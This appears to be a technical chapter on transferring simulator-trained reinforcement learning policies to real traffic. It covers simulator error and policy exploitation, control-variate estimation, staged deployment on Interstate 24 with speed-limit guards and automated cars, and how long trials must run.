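At the example junction, the simulator lets up to two cars too many cross after each phase change. The 90-second plan has 80 phase changes an hour, so the simulator can overcount by up to 160 cars an hour. The 27-second plan has 270, which raises the possible overcount to 540. A policy rewarded for these errors would therefore switch as often as it could, even if its training included no information about lost time being the problem.

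The paper calls this result a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. A policy may encounter many errors that cancel out or have no effect on delay. A large total error is a good reason to collect data there, but it does not prove that a policy can exploit it.

Data from such places also improve the guarantee. If a policy meets some situation up to $\kappa$ times as often as it occurs in the data, the bound on the gap in return grows in proportion to $\kappa$. For the 27-second plan and data recorded under the old plan, $\kappa$ is at least 270/80, or about 3.4. If the policy meets a situation that the data leave out, there is no guarantee.

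The algorithm repeats a cycle in which a critic learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, the simulator learns to reduce the difference, and new data are collected where the critic still finds large errors. This critic evaluates the simulator, not the expected return. Dann and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an agent that must cross a plane from left to right. A wall with one narrow gap blocks its way, and a strong wind in front of and inside the gap pushes the agent downwards. Random movement produces little data there, so the first simulator gets the wind wrong. The critic detects the error, the next rounds collect most of their data near the gap, and the final simulator predicts the wind correctly.

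They then tested the method on five standard control tasks, including a swinging pendulum and a hopping robot. The initial data under-represented sensitive situations, such as contact with the ground. The method reduced the error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The average error over all situations also fell in four tasks, but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 for the pendulum. The method is meant to accept more error elsewhere in exchange for greater accuracy in sensitive situations.

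However, the conventional simulator in this comparison learned only from the initial data, while the new method also collected more, so some of the improvement may come simply from better data. The tests also let the algorithm request the outcome of any action in any state. A road authority cannot do this with real traffic, because it cannot place 15 cars in exact positions to test an action.

In a second, fairer experiment, both methods collected one million steps in the target environment, and the conventional one used a policy that maximised the normal reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely in the two simulators. Policies trained in the new simulator performed close to the optimum on all four tasks, while those trained in the conventional one failed on three. If a signal made one decision every ten seconds, collecting a million steps would take almost four months.

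None of the experiments involved traffic, and the "real" environments were themselves simulations. On a road, the error-seeking policy would also have to run on real traffic. At the example junction it would cause a jam, so an engineer would have to restrict it to plans that drivers can tolerate.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Real runs are harder to obtain than simulated ones, but simulated runs are biased. Suppose an engineer estimates the average delay under the old 90-second plan from 25 independent one-hour runs on the road. If delays vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 s, the standard error of their average is $20/\sqrt{25} = 4$ s. Adding simulated runs would make the estimate vary less but pull it from the true value of 29.7 s towards the simulator's 23.2 s. If the real and simulated averages were weighted equally, the estimate would be 3.25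 s too low on average, however many runs the engineer added.

A *control variate* uses the simulator only to find out whether the 25 real hours were unusually busy or quiet. The engineer simulates each of these hours with the arrivals that the detectors recorded. Many more simulated hours give the simulator's own long-run average. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar X - \lambda\,(\bar Y - \mu_Y)$$

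where $\bar X$ is the average of the real runs, $\bar Y$ the average of the paired simulated runs, and $\mu_Y$ the simulator's long-run average. If the real runs average 33.0 s and the paired simulated runs 26.0 s, the sampled hours were worse than usual, because the simulator's long-run average is 23.2 s. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate becomes 33.0 − 2.8 = 30.2 s. The simulator's bias of 6.5 s cancels out because it is present in both $\bar Y$ and $\mu_Y$.

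With the best choice of $\lambda$, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and the paired simulated delays. For a correlation of 0.9 it falls from 4 s to about 1.7 s. Without a simulator, this precision would take about 130 real runs. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error only to 3.5 s.

The simulator can be wrong about delay without biasing the estimate, but $\mu_Y$ has to come from the same mix of traffic as the real runs. If the long simulation has lighter demand than the road, the correction will subtract too much. The result also applies only to the plan used in the 25 runs, so a new plan needs its own real runs.

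Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, apply the idea to training. Their critic, which estimates the return from an action, learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\delta_{\text{real}}^2 - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[w\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, computed with the next state from either the real system or the simulator. For each real sample, the program also sets the simulator to the same state, takes the same action and computes $\delta_{\text{sim}}$. The weight $w$ makes each situation count as much in the simulated data as in the real data. On average, the two simulated terms cancel, so the critic still learns the real return. They reduce the random error from which situations the small real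 sample happens to contain, but not the random error from what happened next.

In a test with a simulated humanoid robot, the control-variate method estimated returns more accurately than real data alone at every sample size. Plain mixing did better with the smallest sample but fell behind at about 2,000 samples. When Hemo and colleagues used the control-variate method to fine-tune policies for two walking robots, it did about as well as its competitors when the simulator was nearly right. With a very inaccurate simulator, it clearly beat them on one robot, and on the other it tied with a method that discards misleading simulated samples. The "real" robots were simulations with different physical settings, such as gravity and friction.

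At a junction, the method has to set the simulator to the real state, but loop detectors don't measure every vehicle's position and speed. Hemo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest estimating the state from the available measurements. Any error in that estimate would weaken the correlation. The weights $w$ also have to be estimated, so the cancellation is only approximate.

### Outcomes that the deployed policy never produces

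Once a policy runs the signals, the road data contain only the results of its own decisions. Suppose it never gives the side road more than 20 s of green. If cars are still waiting when the light turns red, the records don't show how many more would have crossed in 30 s. Neither GAT's forward model nor a control variate can supply that number. The next simulator learns from these records, and the policy trained in it has no evidence for longer greens, so the gap in the data persists.

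*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop with vending machines. An operator fits a simulator to past sales, uses the policy that performs best in it, and wonders whether demand has changed. If a machine sells out, the operator learns that customers wanted at least as many items as it held, but not whether more would have sold.

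When a simulator learns each action's outcome separately, it keeps its old estimate for an action that nobody tries, even if the real outcome has changed. The paper calls this *lock-in*. The total loss can grow with the square of time. If an untried signal plan starts out equal to the current one and improves by 0.1 s per trip each week, someone who drives through the junction once a week has lost 5.5 s after ten weeks and 21 s after twenty. Refitting the simulator every night doesn't help, because the new data contain no results from the untried plan.

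Parikh and colleagues compare four responses:

| Response | Data it collects | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the simulator unchanged | None for refitting | The system has not changed |
| Refit it on data from the current policy | Outcomes of the policy's own actions | The change has ended, and these data show which action is now best |
| Explore other actions anywhere | Outcomes of untried actions, with no limit on losses | Mistakes are cheap |
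| Run a limited experiment | Outcomes of random actions at selected sites for a fixed period | Mistakes are expensive, and the current policy's data could miss the change or lag behind it |

If the simulator is still exactly right, the first response is best because experiments would have only downsides. This result assumes the simulator was right when the operator first fitted it, but the example junction's simulator was never right.

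In the vending-machine simulations, when stocking mistakes cost little, no response did more than a few percent better than leaving the simulator unchanged. When mistakes were expensive and a hidden change affected only a few machines, refitting on the current policy's data did best. When the change affected many machines, experiments usually did best. Experimenting is therefore not always worthwhile just because some outcomes are unknown.

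The operator sets a budget for the expected loss from an experiment. The simulator computes that loss beforehand, so its errors affect the budget too. Suppose the engineer has corrected the lost time to 10 s and now runs the 67-second cycle. The simulator predicts that a trial of a 50-second cycle would add 3.4 s of delay per vehicle. But if the trial falls in a wet period with a lost time of 14 s, delay will be about 113 s per vehicle instead of 38 s, an increase of about 75 s. The paper's bound on real losses includes a term for such errors, but its experiments always run to their planned end. On a road, someone should be able to stop the trial when the queues get too long.

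### When drivers respond to the policy

Parikh and colleagues assume that an action at one site does not affect outcomes at another. That assumption may be reasonable for vending machines in different towns, but it is wrong for neighbouring junctions. A longer green light at one junction sends more cars to the next, and a faster route attracts drivers from a slower one.

At the example junction, shortening the cycle from 90 to 67 seconds reduces delay from 29.7 to 27.9 s if demand stays the same. According to the same delay formula, 14 more cars an hour on each of the two critical approaches, an increase of just over 2%, would bring the delay back to 29.7 s. The new plan may still benefit the town, since those cars have left another road, but the delay measured at the junction would not improve.

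The new counts can also make the simulator's results misleading. If the engineer enters 644 vehicles an hour as fixed demand and simulates the old plan again, the result is 30.9 s. The new plan then appears to save 1.2 s per vehicle at the junction, although drivers there wait exactly as long as before. The new plan attracted the extra cars, and some of them would not be there under the old one. Training on this demand would mean evaluating every plan with the traffic that the new plan attracts.

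To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how drivers choose routes, and the engineer needs counts from the parallel roads to fit it. Trials should cover whole districts, so that most drivers who switch routes stay within the measured area, and should last long enough for habits to change. Switching plans at random every day measures lost time well but misses most changes of route, because drivers never get used to either plan. If each plan runs for four weeks at a time, a year contains only 13 periods, six or seven for each of two plans.

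## Testing the policy in real traffic

A year-long trial exposes everyone in the district to the new policy, so engineers should find its worst faults before the trial begins. The safest way is to hand over control in stages. Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, is a useful example because policies trained in simulation have controlled real traffic there both through the speed limit signs and through a fleet of 100 cars.

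### Four stages

| Stage | What the policy does | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Live data without control | Receives real measurements and logs its decisions while the old system runs the road | It breaks operating rules, fails when data are missing, or meets traffic very unlike its training traffic |
| Control within hard limits | Runs the equipment at a few sites, with guards that can override it | Guards intervene often, or more and more often, or delays pass a preset limit |
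| Limited trial | Takes turns with the old system | Results are clearly worse than the old system's, or no better at the planned end |
| Wider use | Runs everywhere, with continued logging | Results fall below those of the trial, or a fault returns after a fix |

At the example junction, running the 27-second plan on live data while the old plan still controls the lights would show that the new plan requests 270 phase changes an hour instead of 80. That is a good reason to measure the lost time before going further, but the jam would not appear in this test because the new plan would not be controlling traffic. Suppose the engineer then lets the new plan control the lights with a minimum cycle of 40 s. Real delay would rise to 49 s, and a rule that restores the old plan once average delay has exceeded 40 s for an hour would end the run the same morning.

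After the policy fails in real traffic, the engineer can rerun that hour in the simulator with the same arrivals and signal decisions. If the simulated queues grow as the real ones did, the simulator models this situation correctly, and the fault lies in the policy or its reward. If the simulated queues clear, the simulator needs correcting before anyone uses it for training again.

### Speed limits on Interstate 24

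The signs over Interstate 24 can change their speed limit every 30 seconds. They are mainly meant to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, so that fewer run into the back of a queue. The system started in June 2023 with a rule-based program. On 8 March 2024, a learned policy took over 67 controllers, one per gantry, along 17 miles (27 km) of road in both directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe how they trained, deployed and assessed the policy.

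The training road was a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight controllers upstream of a busy on-ramp. Traffic was heavy for an hour, then fell by half. All controllers run copies of one network, so a policy trained with eight controllers can be used on 67. Each copy receives the speed and density of traffic from two nearby sensors, plus the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The reward penalises high limits in congestion, encourages gradual steps down towards a queue, and favours high limits when the road is clear.

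The team tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road and then used it on the real one without retraining. This is *direct transfer*, the deployment of a simulator-trained policy without any correction for the sim-to-real gap. Four restrictions limit what the policy can display:

- Action masking removes any choice more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream, so a driver never passes a 70 and then a 50.
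- A speed-matching guard corrects some extreme choices. If the policy picks 70 in dense traffic moving at 43 mph, the sign shows 50.
- Another guard enforces the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph at some gantries.
- The last guard removes a single high limit between two lower ones, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

New versions of the policy run on live data for about a month without controlling the signs, and then go through a checklist of tests with the traffic centre's software. The team had released 16 versions by December 2024. When the policy misbehaved on live data before its launch, they refined the masking and the guards and tested again. Such fixes are quick and work well when the policy breaks a rule, but a guard can also hide the reason for a bad decision.

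The training settings probably help explain why direct transfer worked. Only 5% of simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs, although they also held up some of the cars behind them. The policy could therefore do little to change the traffic, and it scored best by choosing limits that fitted the traffic already there. As a result, it had little to gain from errors in how simulated drivers respond to signs. The speed-matching guard has a similar effect on the road, since it rules out what the team calls "more exotic wave dissipation designs". A policy that tries to reshape traffic could achieve more, but it would depend much more on the simulator's accuracy.

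### Measuring the mismatch

In an earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared what the policy observes in the simulator with what it observes on the road. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and from the westbound peak hour on each of ten real days. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance, or average shift, between every pair of these 20 sets.

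The simulated runs were nearly identical to one another. Real days differed more, and the distances between real and simulated sets were the largest. A sensible test is whether simulated traffic differs from a real day no more than one real day differs from another, and the simulator failed it. The simulated sets came from the 17-mile test road, so this comparison does not show how far the seven-mile training scenario was from reality.

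The comparison also covers only what the policy observes. A simulator could reproduce the rush-hour mix of speeds exactly and still be wrong about what drivers do when a speed limit sign changes from 60 to 40. For a signal policy, the response to each action matters far more than the mix of speeds, though the mix may be what matters for a policy that mostly describes traffic.

### How often the guards intervened

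From March to September 2024, the system made 34 million decisions. The table gives the percentage that reached the signs without a guard changing them.

| Gantries | Whole day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Westbound, 70 mph maximum only | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Eastbound, 70 mph maximum only | 97.6% | 86.5% |

The lower figures for all gantries are mostly harmless. The policy does not account for the lower legal maximum at some gantries, so a guard corrects it there whenever the road is clear. The peak-hour figures matter more, because guards changed about one decision in seven on the eastbound road in the afternoon, even at gantries with the normal maximum. The whole-day average is better because the road is clear for much of the day, which makes 70 mph an easy choice. The table counts masked decisions as the policy's own,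 so it does not show how often masking changed the outcome.

The percentages for the first seven weeks were almost the same as those for the full six months, which is good evidence that the policy's behaviour did not drift. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues also treat the high percentages as evidence that the policy is robust to the mismatch with the simulator. That conclusion is too generous, because the guards check only whether the signs follow the rules. A policy that always showed 50 mph on every sign would score 100% because it would never trigger a guard. Like the share of time that comma.ai's drivers kept their system switched on, the percentages measure how much the policy was in control, not its effect on traffic.

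### Whether traffic improved

The 2025 assessment also measured the quality of the warnings, using I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras that tracks individual vehicles on a four-mile section of the road. For 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, Zhang and colleagues simulated cars driving past seven gantries at the recorded speeds. If a car was about to drop below 30 mph, the last sign before the slowdown should have shown 30. The learned policy's signs did so in 88.6% of cases. The older rule-based program, which ran alongside without controlling the signs, would have done so in 74.4%. False warnings made up 1.6% of the learned policy's warnings and 1.7% of the rule-based program's. The comparison is fair because both programs used the same traffic data at the same moments.

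The learned policy's success rate was 98.0% when the team scored it on data from the roadside radar sensors, which also supply its input. The radar data are averages over time and across all lanes, so a short or narrow patch of slow traffic can be missing from both the input and the test. The cameras were independent of the input, so they revealed the missed warnings. Using camera data as input would have raised the policy's success rate from 88.6% to 94.0%, so better sensors could remove almost half of the misses.

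The learned policy also reacted faster to crashes and other unusual events, taking less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based program. The traffic centre's records of these events began more than nine minutes after the events started, and some of its staff now treat an unexpected change in the signs as an alert.

A correct warning helps only if drivers slow down, so the assessment also compared crashes in the year before and the year after the signs started. For the year before, the team used radar data to work out when the signs would have shown a lowered limit.

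| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| At lowered limits | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At the maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate. That number appears to be the 14% fall at lowered limits added to the 12% rise at the maximum limit. Total crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so there were about 5.5% fewer crashes per vehicle.

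A better way to combine the two changes is to assume that, without the signs, crashes at lowered limits would also have risen by 12%, to 20.7 a month. The actual figure of 15.8 is 24% lower. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 2% to 41%. The assumption of an equal rise is strong, because crashes in queues have different causes from crashes on a clear road and may follow a different trend.

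Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash or incident, fell from about 86 to 43 over the year. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop. But the same road project includes signs that close lanes after a crash, which could also prevent secondary crashes. There is no similar road without the signs to compare with.

The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 15 weeks of the year after the launch, up to June 2024, so these crash figures don't test it. They are modest evidence that variable speed limits helped on this road. The evidence that the learned policy is better than the rule-based one comes from the warnings and the reaction times.

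Two later papers about the road do not settle the question. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses camera data from nine weeks of weekday mornings in May to July 2024, when the learned policy was running. The data contain many stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly brake and pull away, so the signs had not eliminated them. Without comparable data from before, nobody can tell whether there were fewer. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a traffic model to calculate what ideal speed limits could achieve on 5.6 km of the road. Over eight congested days, they could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, but the share on individual days ranged from 17% to 89%. These results suggest that speed limits could reduce delay, but also that the outcome of a short trial could depend heavily on which days it covered.

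### One hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, before the signs started, researchers had tried to smooth traffic on Interstate 24 using cars in the traffic itself. When a driver brakes in dense traffic, the driver behind brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backwards as a stop-and-go wave. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which also saves fuel for the cars behind it.

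In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory Data* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues trained a controller for this task on four recorded drives along the road. In each rollout, a lead car replayed part of a recording, the automated car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the automated car. Replay is much less of a problem here than in most driving simulators, because a real driver in front would hardly have reacted to the car behind. The exception is lane changing, since other drivers are more likely to move into a larger gap. The team left lane changes out of training, and when they added them in testing, the controller smoothed the waves less well.

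The reward penalised fuel use and hard acceleration. A policy could do well on both by simply stopping, so the team also penalised gaps that were too small or too large. A separate failsafe brakes whenever the time to a collision falls to six seconds or less, and it deliberately overestimates the automated car's speed $v$:

$$h_{\min} = 6\left[\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

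If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the smallest permitted gap $h_{\min}$ is 30 m. If the lead car slows to 20 m/s, the smallest permitted gap grows to 90 m. The failsafe does not depend on anything the policy learned in the simulator.

The team reports that in simulations using recorded drives with many traffic waves, the controller cut fuel use by over 15% when one car in every 25 was automated.

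The road test used 100 cars of three makes. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a central program sent target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car combined them with its own sensor readings. Some cars accepted acceleration commands, while others allowed changes only to their cruise control settings. The central program's traffic data were about three minutes old, long enough for a traffic wave to have moved on. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the learned controllers went from simulation to these cars.

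Lee and colleagues designed the system to accept both learned and conventional controllers, and they could choose the next controller using data from a test that had ended less than 24 hours earlier. This was sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a difference between two days may come from a change of controller or from the traffic.

The published evidence of an effect on traffic is thin. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a secondhand summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This does not confirm the simulated result, which covers all the cars in a platoon in which 4% are automated. The road figure covers traffic near the controlled cars, which made up "upwards of 2%" of local traffic according to *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department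 of Energy. Cars near a controlled car may also have been in a different lane or a different part of the jam from those further away. The test showed that learned controllers can run in ordinary cars in real rush-hour traffic. Showing an effect on the whole road would take many days of testing, some with the controllers on and some with them off.

### How many days a trial needs

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a new signal plan changes the average delay by 2 s. Daily average delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 s. The usual formula for the number of days under each plan is

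$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to detect. The value 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the plans are equally good. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real change of that size four times out of five. Here the result is 2 × 7.84 × 36/4, or about 141 days under each plan. If only weekdays count, that is more than a year in total.

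At the example junction, the 67-second cycle saves 1.8 s rather than 2 s, which raises the required trial length to 174 days per plan. Five mornings under each plan would detect only a change of about 1.8 standard deviations, or nearly 11 s. A trial that short can reveal a jam but not a modest improvement, so finding "no significant difference" after a week is very weak evidence that the plans perform equally well.

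Using the simulator as a control variate, to adjust for how busy each day was, can shorten the trial. If simulated and real delay have a correlation of 0.9, the trial falls from 141 days to about 27, and with a correlation of 0.5 it falls to about 106. A trial that runs each plan for weeks at a time needs more days than the formula gives, because the formula treats days as independent and days in the same week share weather and roadworks.

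The engineer should fix the number of trial days in advance. Checking the result every evening and stopping as soon as it looks significant makes a false success much more likely. The trial should still be stopped at any moment if a safety rule requires it.

Crashes take even longer to compare than delays. Interstate 24 had 15.8 crashes a month at lowered limits. At that rate, detecting a 20% reduction with the same statistical power would take about 22 months under each program.

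### How many kilometres without a crash

For an automated car, the most important events may not occur during a trial. If events happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per million kilometres, the chance of none in one million kilometres is $e^{-\lambda}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is 3.0. A million kilometres without an event therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 events per million kilometres. A single event would raise the bound to 4.7.

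Such a bound is useful for minor crashes, though not impressive by human standards. It is nearly worthless for deaths. If human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million km, a car would have to drive 300 million km without one to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is 20% better, with the 80% power used above, would take about 18 billion km. This agrees with an estimate by Kalra and Paddock, cited in *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019), that road tests would need billions of kilometres.

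No company can drive that far before release, so the case for safety also has to rest on simulation, test tracks and events more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking. These help only if they predict serious crashes, which also has to be checked on the road. Each software update weakens the evidence from earlier driving, because the new version may behave differently in the situations that matter.

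### Checking that a fix has worked

Wider use will expose faults that the trial was too short to reveal. An engineer can recreate such a fault in the simulator, retrain the policy until the fault no longer occurs, and release the new version. But if the simulator lacks whatever made the real situation difficult, the policy can pass the simulated cases and fail again on the road.

The engineer therefore has to keep counting encounters and failures after the release. Suppose an automated car failed to give way in one of every 200 encounters of a certain kind, and the new version has now handled 100 such encounters correctly. Even if the fix did nothing, there was a 61% chance of this result. That chance falls to 5% only after about 600 encounters without a failure. Kilometres are a poor substitute for encounters, because a car can drive a long way without meeting the situation.

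If the fault returns, the test that approved the fix was wrong too. Before training another version, the engineer should run the new failure in the simulator. If the policy passes there, more training on the same scenarios is unlikely to help, and the engineer should instead find out what the simulation leaves out.
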